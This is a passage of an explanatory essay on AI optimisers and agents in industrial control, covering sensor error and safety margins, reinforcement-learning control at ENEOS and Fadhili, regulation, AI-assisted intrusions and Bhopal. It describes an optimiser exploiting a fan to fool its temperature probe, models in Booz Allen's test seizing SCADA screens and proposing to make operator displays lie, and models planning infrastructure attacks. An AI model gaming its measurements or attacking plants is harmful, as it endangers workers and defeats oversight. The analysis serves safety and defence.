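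Other protections use no software. A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure in a vessel overcomes it. A mechanical stop is a piece of metal that keeps a valve from opening beyond a certain point, however hard the valve's motor turns. Software can't override either device, but each protects against only one thing. A relief valve does nothing about fumes from overheated plastic, and a stop that lets in enough gas to heat the oven on a January morning may let in too much in July.

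Finally, people can take over by switching a controller to manual, closing a valve by hand or pressing an emergency stop. This protection can weaken without anyone noticing. The CISA guidance warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run the equipment without it.

Engineers estimate the value of these protections by multiplying probabilities. If faults in the ordinary controls would overheat the oven once in ten years, and the trip fails one time in a hundred, an uncontrolled overheating should happen about once in 1,000 years. This assumes that the two failures are independent. They would not be if the trip shared the controller's probe, because both would miss any overheating that the probe failed to detect. MCAS, the flight software in the Boeing 737 MAX, had the same weakness because it took its reading from one sensor at a time.

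The result also depends on how often the trip has to act. Suppose an optimiser runs the oven so close to its limit that the trip has to act once a month instead of once in ten years. If the trip still fails one time in a hundred, uncontrolled overheating would occur about once every eight years on average. That is 120 times as often as before, although the safety system has not changed.

### Harm without any subgoal

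Suppose an optimiser now chooses the oven's setpoint. Its objective is the number of coated clips per hour, and each extra degree adds 10. The engineers have given it a rule that the measured temperature must not go above 200°C. The optimiser chooses 200°C because every lower setting would produce fewer clips.

The probe is slightly inaccurate. Its error is normally distributed (a bell-shaped curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1°C. If the reading is the true temperature plus the error, then

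true temperature = 200 − error

when the reading is 200. The oven is therefore above the limit whenever the error is negative, which is half the time. The program has obeyed its rule throughout.

The engineers can lower the maximum setpoint by a margin of m degrees. The chance that the oven is too hot is then 1 − Φ(m), where Φ(m) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below m.

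| Margin | Chance of being above 200°C | Clips lost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 |
| 1°C | 16% | 10 |
| 1.64°C | 5% | 16 |
| 2.33°C | 1% | 23 |

A margin of 1.64°C reduces output by about 131,000 clips over a run of 8,000 hours. The objective includes those clips but not the fumes, so this optimiser would never operate with a margin unless somebody imposed one.

The meaning of "half the time" depends on the kind of error. If the error changes from one reading to the next, the controller can average 100 readings, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.1°C and the necessary margin to about 0.16°C. If the error is constant because the probe is out of adjustment, averaging doesn't help. In a company with many ovens, about half would then run too hot all year, and the people beside those ovens would breathe all the fumes, while the rest of the ovens would stay below the limit.

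Sensors can also become less accurate. If the probe starts to read 3°C too low on average, the 1.64°C margin is no longer enough. The chance that the oven is too hot rises from 5% to 91%, while the display still shows a steady 198.36°C.

A program that monitors sensor readings may miss a faulty sensor. According to etn.se's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn*, a Swedish news report, the research institute RISE had AI agents monitor a simulated timber kiln, diagnose faults and request actions within fixed limits. A humidity sensor gradually began to give false readings. None of the AI models identified the fault and no alarm went off, although the simulated timber was damaged. The experiment covered one fault in one simulated kiln, so it provides little evidence of how often agents would miss other faults, but it suggests that an AI supervisor is a poor replacement for a second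 sensor.

The trip at 205°C limits how far the oven can overheat if a probe breaks or a valve sticks open. Ordinary measurement error is very unlikely to set it off, since the error would have to be five standard deviations for the oven to reach 205°C while the reading was 200°C, and the chance of that is about one in 3.5 million. The limit is approximate, because the trip's own probe has some error and the hot oven walls keep giving off heat after the gas stops. The trip would also let the oven run at 204°C for months, so the plant still needs the margin to make overheating rare.

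An optimiser's search can make the measurement error worse. Suppose it also controls a fan, and at one speed the fan blows cool air over the probe but not over the clips. The probe then reads 200°C while the clips are at 208°C, and the plastic hardens faster, so the line produces more. A program that tries settings and keeps whichever scores best will settle on that fan speed, even if it has no model of the probe and no plan to deceive anyone.

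In this case the trip, which has its own probe, would shut off the gas. But each trip stops production, and a program that learned from the lost output might then routinely hold the clips just below the emergency limit of 205°C. To prevent this, engineers have to treat every trip as a fault that needs an explanation, even when the trip worked.

None of this requires the optimiser to resist shutdown or seek resources. However, the damage is limited to the oven, and an engineer can find the cause by comparing the two probes.

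### Advice, approval and control

Chai (2026), in *From Automation to Autonomy*, a presentation for the Japanese automation company Yokogawa, distinguishes software that supports a person's decision, software that recommends one, and software that decides and acts while a person oversees it. For questions of safety, a slightly different division is more useful:

- With advice, the program displays a recommendation, and a person who agrees with it enters the new value.
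- With approved changes, the program prepares the change itself, but the change takes effect only after a person accepts it.
- With unsupervised control, the program changes the value and nobody approves each change, though operators may watch and can usually stop it.

Much of what companies call industrial AI gives advice. At a TotalEnergies refinery in Texas, a Honeywell system warns operators about developing problems in a unit that processes heavy oil. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that the system forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarms went off. Five events are too few to show how reliable the system is, and the report does not mention false warnings.

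The German chemical company Evonik uses models trained on more than a million process simulations to recommend operating conditions at its plants in Marl and Antwerp. After operators of one distillation process began using a display based on such a model in late 2024, daily steam consumption fell by an average of 6%, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, though a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Operators still review the recommendations, but Evonik is developing a way to transfer them to the control system automatically, so the models may soon gain authority without any change to their objective.

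A program that only gives advice can also gain control without a new connection to the equipment. In the chemical plant where Yokogawa later installed its software, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. Someone who has approved thousands of sensible recommendations has little reason to examine the next one closely. If the operators accept every recommendation, the program has much more authority in practice than the diagram of the plant shows.

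### Learning programs that set the controls

Google announced in 2018 that machine-learning software was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, the software predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose those that would use the least energy while meeting safety constraints. Operators could switch back to ordinary control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

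Yokogawa tried something more hazardous in 2022, at a plant in Yokkaichi then owned by the Japanese company JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. The plant makes butadiene, a flammable gas used in synthetic rubber. One of its distillation towers runs partly on waste heat, and steam makes up any shortfall. The operators had to keep the liquid in the tower at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible. Chai says more conventional automation had failed at this task.

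Yokogawa used reinforcement learning, and Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the companies increased the program's authority step by step:

1. They built a simulator from the plant's data and trained the program there, so its early mistakes could not damage anything.
2. Engineers checked its actions, and sent it back for more training if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy savings were doubtful.
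3. For six months the program only gave advice, and operators entered the values they accepted.
4. The program then controlled the valves itself, within fixed limits.

It ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without operators taking over or the product failing its specification. Over the following year it kept the process stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and used about 40% less steam than manual control. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023.

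A manager from ENEOS said in 2026 that the learning program had been in routine use for more than four years. Chai said in a presentation that year that it had been in full operation for three. The figures may differ only because one is counted from the trial and the other from the formal adoption. Either is a long time for a learning program to have directly controlled part of a chemical plant.

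The record comes from the companies that built and bought the system, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The 40% is also a comparison with people adjusting valves by hand, not with the best possible conventional controller. The most useful safety figure would be how often the fixed limits blocked an action the program had selected, but the article doesn't report this.

The restrictions on the program probably matter at least as much as its good behaviour. It controls a single tower, the ordinary alarms and safety systems stay active, and operators can switch it off and return to conventional control. The ENEOS manager said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The tower also has only two valves, so the program has few ways to find a strange solution like the fan that cools the probe.

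A newer, larger installation is at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where Aramco and Yokogawa have put several reinforcement-learning programs in control of the unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas. These gases usually include hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports preliminary savings of 10–15% in steam and in amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% in electricity.

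The companies again began with a simulator, extended control one section at a time, and left the plant's interlocks in place. An interlock blocks a command unless certain conditions hold. For example, it can keep a burner's gas valve closed while the fan is off. Engineer Live also reports that the programs can adapt to situations outside their training. This claim most needs independent evidence, because a simulator tests only situations that somebody thought to include.

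Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, wants to go further and run a whole control room with AI. In January 2026 it announced a successful trial with Honeywell in a working plant. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) lists potential efficiency improvements of up to 20% based on the results, not improvements the plant has already achieved.

### Language-model agents in industry

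The programs at ENEOS and Fadhili, which are not language models, each have a limited set of readings and actions, so engineers can at least list everything they could do. Language-model agents can do a wider range of things, and suppliers have so far mostly given them tasks further from direct control of equipment.

Emerson offers agents that engineers can talk to about a process simulation, or use to plan a refinery's production and crude oil purchases (Emerson, 2026). A separate Emerson product for power stations and waterworks has five AI agents that work in the background, for example ranking alarms when hundreds sound at once. According to Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents*, these agents monitor and make recommendations. Even recommendations give them some influence over safety, because an operator who trusts the ranking may never look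 at the alarm ranked last.

Rockwell Automation, an American maker of industrial controllers, has previewed agents that write changes to the programs inside those controllers. An engineer can request a change in ordinary language. iProUP's *Cómo la IA empieza a programar máquinas en fábricas* reports that engineers test each change in a simulation and approve it before it reaches a machine. They have more to check than when they approve a setpoint, because a bad change to the program could remove the limits that a setpoint has to pass.

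Other suppliers leave more room for unsupervised control. Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise are developing agents that will "recommend or initiate corrective actions", according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*. The companies say staff will stay in control of critical decisions, but someone will have to define which ones are critical. Sight Machine (2026), a software company, sells groups of agents that at first only give recommendations, and a manufacturer can let them control particular settings directly as they prove reliable. Staff assign each agent an objective, such as fewer defects or higher output, so the omission in the coating oven's objective is a practical concern.

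These announcements come from vendors, and they describe what customers will be able to do more often than what they have done. TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* describes present use as mostly coordination, such as deciding which technician should look at a machine. Few organisations use such agents in production, partly because they can't yet verify that the agents will work reliably. The pattern at ENEOS suggests this could change plant by plant, as each company gains confidence in a program that has only been giving advice.

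### The December 2025 guidance

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published their joint advice on AI in operational technology. They organised it under four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff accordingly.
2. Consider whether the plant needs AI at all, and examine the data, the supplier and the difficulties of connecting it to older equipment.
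3. Establish governance, with clear responsibilities, and test the system away from live production first.
4. Build in oversight and failsafe practices, so that people can detect a failure and the plant can run without the AI.

The NSA (2025), one of the American agencies, summarises the second principle as using AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. The guidance is voluntary and rests on the agencies' expertise rather than on a count of accidents. It covers language models and AI agents as well as simpler learning systems.

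One of the agencies' main concerns is drift. A model can become less accurate when it receives data unlike its training data, or when the company changes the process. If the clip plant switched to a thicker coating, a model trained on thin coatings might be badly wrong about how the clips heat up. But Chai reports that the ENEOS program adapted after engineers modified the plant in its second year of operation, with no model changes or tuning. The agencies recommend that owners set safe operating bounds, monitor the model's results and return to non-AI control if performance falls below a threshold.

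Monitoring can produce many false alarms, which the agencies ask owners to compare with the base rate of real faults. Suppose a program checks the oven every hour for 8,000 hours, and four of those checks coincide with a real fault. If the program catches all four but also gives a false alarm in 1% of the other checks, it will sound about 84 alarms, of which 80 are false. A tired operator could learn to ignore the alarms.

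CISA and its partners warn that someone could manipulate an AI system's data, model or software to get around safety measures. People could also weaken those measures without an attack. If an optimiser ran the oven so close to its 205°C trip point that it kept tripping, a manager under pressure might raise the trip point to 210°C to stop the interruptions.

The agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. They consider the models too unreliable because they can invent a plausible but false reading or explanation. The agencies do not object to every use of language models, and expect them to be used mainly on business networks, perhaps with data exported from the plant.

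The rule is easy to apply to a trip, whose only purpose is safety, but harder to apply to a setpoint. Raising the oven from 190°C to 195°C is a production decision, but raising it from 199°C to 201°C is also a safety decision, and the same program might make both. A fixed maximum in the controller would separate production decisions from safety decisions, because the language model could then choose only temperatures that an engineer had already judged safe.

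The agencies advise owners to limit active control by any kind of AI without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They prefer designs that send data out of the plant without giving the AI system lasting access to the plant. The ENEOS program goes further than a cautious reading of this advice would allow, because nobody approves each valve movement. But it follows the advice on testing, fixed bounds and a return to conventional control, and the agencies do not recommend banning unsupervised control.

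### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for uses of AI that it classifies as high-risk, though these rules do not apply yet. Annex III lists these uses, including AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An example is a program that monitors water pressure to protect a network of pipes.

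The company that provides such a system has to manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and have the system log events. It must also show that the system is accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose, and assess whether it complies with the rules before selling it. It has to design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stop it in a safe state. The waterworks or power company that uses the system has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation and keep its logs for at least six months.

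These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of a product covered by separate EU safety law, such as a lift.

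DLA Piper explains that, under the amended rules for products, AI used only to optimise performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The firm contrasts software that saves energy, whose failure may only waste energy, with software that detects dangerous overheating and shuts a machine down. The optimiser in the coating oven falls between these examples, because its purpose is production but its failure could fill the room with fumes. Its owner might argue that the independent trip removes the danger, but the trip would let the oven stay at 204°C indefinitely.

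Whether this test covers infrastructure is less certain. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* places the change in Article 6(1a), beside the rules for products, and says it applies from August 2028. A different paragraph covers Annex III systems, with an earlier date. A water company would be unwise to assume that calling its program an optimiser exempts it.

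The amending law removed factory machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The European Commission must instead add requirements for AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation. The passage in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) concerns AI that is a safety component, so a lot of ordinary optimisation may remain outside it.

Chemical production is not on the Annex III list either. If a European company copied the ENEOS system, the AI Act's high-risk duties would apply only through product law, and only if the program counted as a safety component. The company would still have to obey older European rules on major accidents and pressure equipment, which apply whether a person or a program chooses the setpoint.

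## How network access can turn into physical damage

The optimiser in the coating oven can raise the temperature because its owner connected it to the controls. A program can also gain control of machinery because somebody made a mistake in a network or because a criminal is directing it. Wrecking a plant takes more than the ability to send commands, and most intruders who have reached industrial equipment have done little damage.

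### Four routes to the machinery

A program can gain command of industrial equipment by any of these routes:

- Access granted for the task. The company connects the program to the equipment it is supposed to run and to little else, as ENEOS did with the two valves on its distillation tower.
- Access granted too widely. The company gives the program permission to do more than its task requires.
- Access through a misconfiguration. A mistake leaves open a path that the network's owner believes is closed.
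- Use by a human attacker. A person directs the program at somebody else's equipment.

A program that has been given access for its task can do harm without being able to break into computers. This can happen if its objective omits something, as in the coating oven, or if staff let it bypass a safety procedure, a risk that CISA and its partners warn of in their guidance. Such access also tends to grow, as it did at ENEOS, and the IEEE Computer Society expects other companies to gradually give agents more autonomy too.

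Companies can grant too much access without deciding to. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article, gives the example of a tool that predicts when a motor will need maintenance. The tool doesn't need to change the motor's speed, edit the operators' display or rewrite inspection records, but a hurried engineer might give it a single account that can do all three. In the clip plant, a program that predicts faults, given similarly broad access, could accidentally overheat the oven even though it was never meant to control temperature.

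A path left open by a misconfiguration is harmless if the program never looks for one. A process optimiser that only chooses setpoints won't look, but an agent that can explore a network might. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. It is unclear whether any of the AI companies' own incidents that year involved industrial equipment.

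When a human attacker uses a program, the attacker supplies the goal, and the program may do exactly what the attacker wants. These cases therefore provide little evidence about badly specified objectives. They are still the best evidence of what software can do inside an industrial network, because attackers, and testers imitating them, have tried much harder than any other users of AI to reach machinery.

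### Booz Allen's laboratory test

On 6 October 2026 the American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published preliminary results from a test in which AI models attacked a replica factory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, with hundreds of office and industrial devices. The equipment included real controllers, sensors, a motor drive, a robotic arm and SCADA software for supervising the plant. Booz Allen arranged the network in zones like those of a working plant.

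The firm's staff told the models which parts of the network to work in and gave them general directions, but no source code, engineering documents or advice about industrial equipment. The firm used two leading models and declined to name them, according to InfoCom's Greek article *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). The models needed a person's approval before they exploited any weakness, and again before they took any action with a physical effect.

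The models met all eight objectives Booz Allen had set. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrator rights, mapped the arm's protected zones and limits of movement, and moved it, all within minutes.

In the test of the SCADA software, a model first altered a version of the operators' screen that the control room wasn't using. When nothing changed on the displays, it identified the version in use and took over the whole screen. It also found that a single gateway, a computer that passes messages between parts of the network, already had trusted connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. An attacker who controlled the gateway would have had a path to all of them, so overly wide access could lead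 to extensive damage.

The model wrote that it could send commands to the controllers and at the same time "make the operator screens lie". Eurasia Review points out that this was an inference. The test did not show that false readings would deceive a real operator.

Firewalls, divisions between zones and security software on individual computers delayed or blocked some of the models' actions, or flagged them as unusual. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting prevented the models from starting a motor remotely. The models often found another method or path, but they mostly relied on default passwords and commands that the devices accept in normal use. With existing technology, a plant can change its passwords and restrict which computers may reach the controllers.

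Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the result because it sells security services for industrial systems, and worried plant owners are likely customers. Its page *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 security assessments of such systems. The firm also built the testbed and chose the eight objectives. Even if those objectives were a random sample of similar tasks, eight successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 69%, which would produce eight out of eight roughly 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05).

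Independent researchers would have to repeat the test to find out how widely the result applies. They may soon be able to do so on Stormbreaker, a government testbed for language models and agents in power systems and industrial networks. The U.S. Department of Energy announced it in *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026).

Because of the approval rule, the test could measure how quickly and skilfully the models attacked when people told them to, but not whether they would attack unasked. The rule gives a plant owner little reassurance, since a criminal would approve every step. However, the models did not damage anything. They moved a robotic arm in a controlled way, which shows that they could command one machine. InfoCom reports that the effects in a real plant would depend on its equipment and mechanical safeguards.

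### A hardened company network

AI models took much longer to break into a better-defended network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, designed to be hard to attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published in December. Despite its name, the fictional company does commercial research, and its network has corporate, management and research sections but no factory.

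Two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, obtained an administrator's credentials for the research section in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the protections in Windows, and no security staff were watching the network. A mistake in a router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the computers in between. The network had this flaw even though security specialists had helped to build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped to review its design. A real plant, with equipment built up over decades and many contractors, is likely to have more flaws like this.

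The 15.4 hours are nearly 60 times the 16 minutes that a model in Booz Allen's test took to get from the outer defences to the control zone. The networks and goals were different, and the models may have been too, so the ratio does not measure how much good defences help. But the extra time could matter a great deal, because security staff have a reasonable chance of noticing an intruder during 15 hours of activity and almost none in 16 minutes. An attacker starting from the internet would also often have to cross a company network like Zero Energy before reaching the industrial one.

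### AI in real intrusions

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. One was Monterrey's water and drainage utility. The industrial security company Dragos investigated that intrusion, and Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* describes what Dragos found.

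The attacker was looking for data to steal. Claude, which had written a 17,000-line program for the intrusion, identified a gateway to the utility's industrial systems as a valuable target. The attacker then told Claude to attack it. Claude's attempt to guess the passwords failed because the utility had chosen them reasonably well. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems or saw anything behind the gateway.

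WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* adds that the models produced no new techniques for attacking industrial systems, but greatly sped up the use of publicly available ones. The case is also weak evidence for instrumental convergence, because a person decided to target the gateway, although Claude had identified it as important without being asked about it specifically.

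A campaign against Siemens controllers in the United States came closer to the machinery. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned of it on 19 August 2026 in the advisory *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. The attackers look for controllers left exposed to the internet or otherwise poorly protected. They use AI to write scripts that resemble ordinary monitoring tools but can read and change a controller's data and program. Their main targets are in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

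The agencies judge that the attackers are probably studying their targets and testing their tools so they can cause disruption later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University similarly describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks. The agencies also say that AI greatly reduces the time and expertise needed to write such scripts, though they give no measurements. Their list of targets includes safety controllers, and an attacker who altered one might remove a protection that the plant relies on when other safeguards fail.

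The advisory does not name a country, but Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) says a link to suspected Iranian attacks on American water systems is likely. Many owners may not know that their controllers are exposed, because a contractor may have set up remote access for its own convenience. In such a plant, a human attacker gets in through the misconfigured remote access.

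### From access to damage

Attacks with physical effects are still rare. Waterfall Security Solutions, an Israeli security vendor, counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. Any such count depends on what qualifies as a physical effect, since stopping a production line for a day is one even if nothing breaks. It also misses attacks that the victims kept quiet.

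The security company Kaspersky listed roughly 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, but only a few reached the machinery. Over about six months that year, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states, causing pressure loss and flooding, and put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI.

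Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known program to have destroyed machinery. It attacked Siemens controllers at Natanz in Iran that ran centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. It changed the centrifuges' speed in ways that damaged them while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It ruined about 1,000 of them, by a common estimate. Stuxnet infected many thousands of other computers without doing such damage, because it acted only when it found the particular arrangement of equipment that its makers expected.

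Nobody steered Stuxnet once it was inside the plant. It had no consciousness or judgement, and it was not an optimiser, because it did not search for ways to damage the centrifuges. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, had worked out beforehand which commands would damage them, and reportedly tested Stuxnet on real centrifuges.

In 2017 the Triton malware infected safety controllers, the equipment that is supposed to prevent disasters, at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Its makers understood these controllers well enough to write software that could change their programs, but they made a mistake. Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the process down safely. Nobody was hurt, and the investigation that followed uncovered the malware.

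If the Triton attackers had silently disabled the safety system and then pushed the process past its limits, people could have died. A physical key switch on the controllers might have stopped the attack. In one position, the switch blocks changes to the controllers' programs, but staff had left it in a position that allowed them.

More recently, an intruder at an Israeli food producer took over a refrigeration system's valves and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, partly because the replacement compressors did not match the originals. Profero, the company that handled the response, attributes the campaign to a group directed by the Iranian state.

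Another piece of malware, ZionSiphon, was meant to attack Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. The security company Darktrace found that an error in its target check makes the program delete itself. The function meant to raise the chlorine level and the pressure only adds text to a file. Darktrace says an activated version could have done real damage, but somebody would first have to write most of the code that causes it.

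| Case | Reached the equipment | Knowledge of the equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Yes | Very detailed, and reportedly tested | About 1,000 centrifuges ruined, on a common estimate |
| Triton | Yes, the safety controllers | Detailed, but with a mistake | Safe shutdown |
| Israeli food producer | Yes | Enough to know what would ruin a compressor | Compressors destroyed |
| ZionSiphon | No known case | Knew what to change, but not how | Deletes itself |
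| Monterrey | No | A model recognised the gateway | No known effect on the control systems |

### Whether process knowledge is the scarce ingredient

Help Net Security concludes from Kaspersky's list that attackers mostly lack knowledge of the industrial process, which it calls the "scarce ingredient". Kaspersky's researchers are less specific, saying many modern attempted attacks on industrial equipment look "either timid, lazy, or clumsy".

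An intruder who reaches the coating oven's controller and raises the target temperature to 250°C will set off the trip at 205°C. The trip closes the gas valve, the plant loses some production and an engineer investigates. To do lasting damage, the intruder would have to know that the trip exists, how it works and what else in the plant could fail without setting it off.

A rough calculation separates this knowledge from the other obstacles:

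chance of damage = a × k × s

Here a is the chance that an intruder reaches the controls, k is the chance that someone who has reached them chooses commands that could do serious damage, and s is the chance that the protections then fail to stop it. With invented values of 10%, 5% and 1%, about one attempt in 20,000 succeeds. If a language model raised k from 5% to 50%, the chance of success would rise to one in 2,000. If the intruder could instead disable the trip half the time, it would rise to one in 400, even without help from a model.

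An intruder's knowledge also affects how well the protection works. When an ordinary fault overheats the oven, the trip fails only by chance, but a knowledgeable intruder can look for commands that the trip does not catch. An engineer who estimates s from past faults will therefore be too optimistic about a deliberate attack.

The refrigeration case supports the claim well. Sending a command to an industrial controller is easy, but only someone who understands refrigeration would know that those valve positions would break the compressors. An even stronger example is fast16, a sabotage program uncovered by the research team SentinelLabs, whose core components date from 2005. It alters the results of engineering simulations without touching machinery, and some of its triggers respond only to calculations relevant to nuclear weapons. Its makers must have understood weapon design, and engineers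 saw no sign that their results were wrong.

ZionSiphon is a weaker example than Help Net Security suggests. The program deletes itself because of a programming error, which knowledge of chlorine would not have fixed, although its missing functions suggest that its makers also didn't know how to manipulate a water plant. Triton's makers had a great deal of specialist knowledge and still failed. Both groups also needed careful testing, which is hard for an attacker who cannot practise on the victim's equipment.

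An attacker who only wants to interrupt production can stop a machine without understanding what it makes. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*, a Turkish news report, notes that industrial systems are so sensitive to unexpected commands that even a failed attack can halt a plant. Knowledge of the industrial process matters most when the attacker wants to destroy equipment or hurt people before anyone notices.

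Motives also help to explain why such attacks are rare. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that organised criminals want money and that hurting people is bad for business. Governments have to consider retaliation. Between September and November 2025, the network company Cato recorded more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices, but all the attempts to change anything came from one machine. This pattern fits such restraint, although a lack of knowledge among the senders could explain it equally well.

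### How much of that knowledge language models supply

Language models already have a good deal of general engineering knowledge. In Booz Allen's test, a model found a protective relay, a device that cuts the power when it detects an electrical fault, and recognised it as critical to safety. In Monterrey, Claude recognised the industrial gateway. A model might also have helped the makers of ZionSiphon with their programming error.

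The security company Frenos measured how well models can plan an attack when given information about a target. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that Frenos tested ten models, which made 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan for attacking industrial systems such as waterworks and power networks. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best non-American model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the best American model in 5.2%.

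Yeniçağ gives a much lower rate of "full success" for the three best models, between 17.9% and 31.9%. If that figure counts only plans with every step right, most of the workable plans still contained a mistake. Frenos said that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have, and that the study did not show AI finding targets or carrying out attacks without human direction. Like Booz Allen, Frenos sells security to the owners of such plants.

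A plan that works in a simulation can fail in a particular plant because of details no textbook contains. A model's training data may cover how compressors fail in general, but it won't show that the engineers at one food producer replaced a valve last spring. Attackers can try to get such details from the plant itself. Dragos reports that several groups have been mapping control loops and stealing configuration files and alarm data, and the American agencies think the attackers in the Siemens campaign are reading data from controllers for a similar purpose. A model could help attackers interpret what they stole, which used to take a specialist.

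Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, worries that public manuals and technical drawings now let anyone determined enough learn how a plant's controls work. Kaspersky expects that the questions industrial companies ask public chatbots will eventually help attackers too. This is more speculative, because a chatbot could reveal one company's details to a stranger only if its maker trained it on those conversations and it reproduced the details accurately.

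Testing is still the hardest part of an attack to replace. Stuxnet's makers reportedly had real centrifuges to practise on, and most attackers have nothing comparable. The models in Booz Allen's test could try something, see that the screen had not changed and try again. In a working plant, a failed attempt may shut the process down and alert the staff, as an error in the Triton attack did.

An industrial optimiser starts with much of what these attackers lack. The company connects it to the equipment and trains it on the plant's data, so it has a working model of how that process responds. The ENEOS program was trained in a simulator of its tower before it controlled any valves. An optimiser is not designed to cause damage, but somebody who managed to change its objective could use its model of the process without learning any refrigeration or chemistry. The fixed limits on its valves and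 the plant's separate safety systems would still apply, unless the intruder could change those too.

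## What would turn damage at one plant into a global catastrophe

An optimiser that got past the limits and safety systems at one plant could kill the people nearby. A regional disaster would require many sites to fail together. A global catastrophe would require the destruction to keep growing or recurring after people had noticed it and begun to resist. A program could well be able to defeat one plant's safety systems but be far from able to cause either of the larger disasters.

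### What one plant can do

The worst industrial accident in history shows how much harm a single site can do. Late on 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous, volatile liquid, at a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal. They reacted, and heat and pressure rose until a safety valve gave way at around one in the morning. The gas spread over a city of about a million people, most of them asleep.

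*The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) estimates that 3,800 people died immediately. It also reports estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. The Indian government said the gas had reached more than half a million people, while *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1* puts potential exposures at more than 200,000.

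Software did not cause the disaster. The plant had a refrigeration unit to cool the tank, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it, but none was working that night. Staff had turned the scrubber off three weeks earlier and drained the refrigeration unit's coolant for use elsewhere in the plant. The flare had been out of service for three months.

These three failures were linked. The plant was running at a quarter of its capacity, and its managers had orders to close it and prepare it for sale. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* lists cuts in staffing, pay, training and the maintenance of safeguards. A shortage of money can disable every protection in a plant at about the same time.

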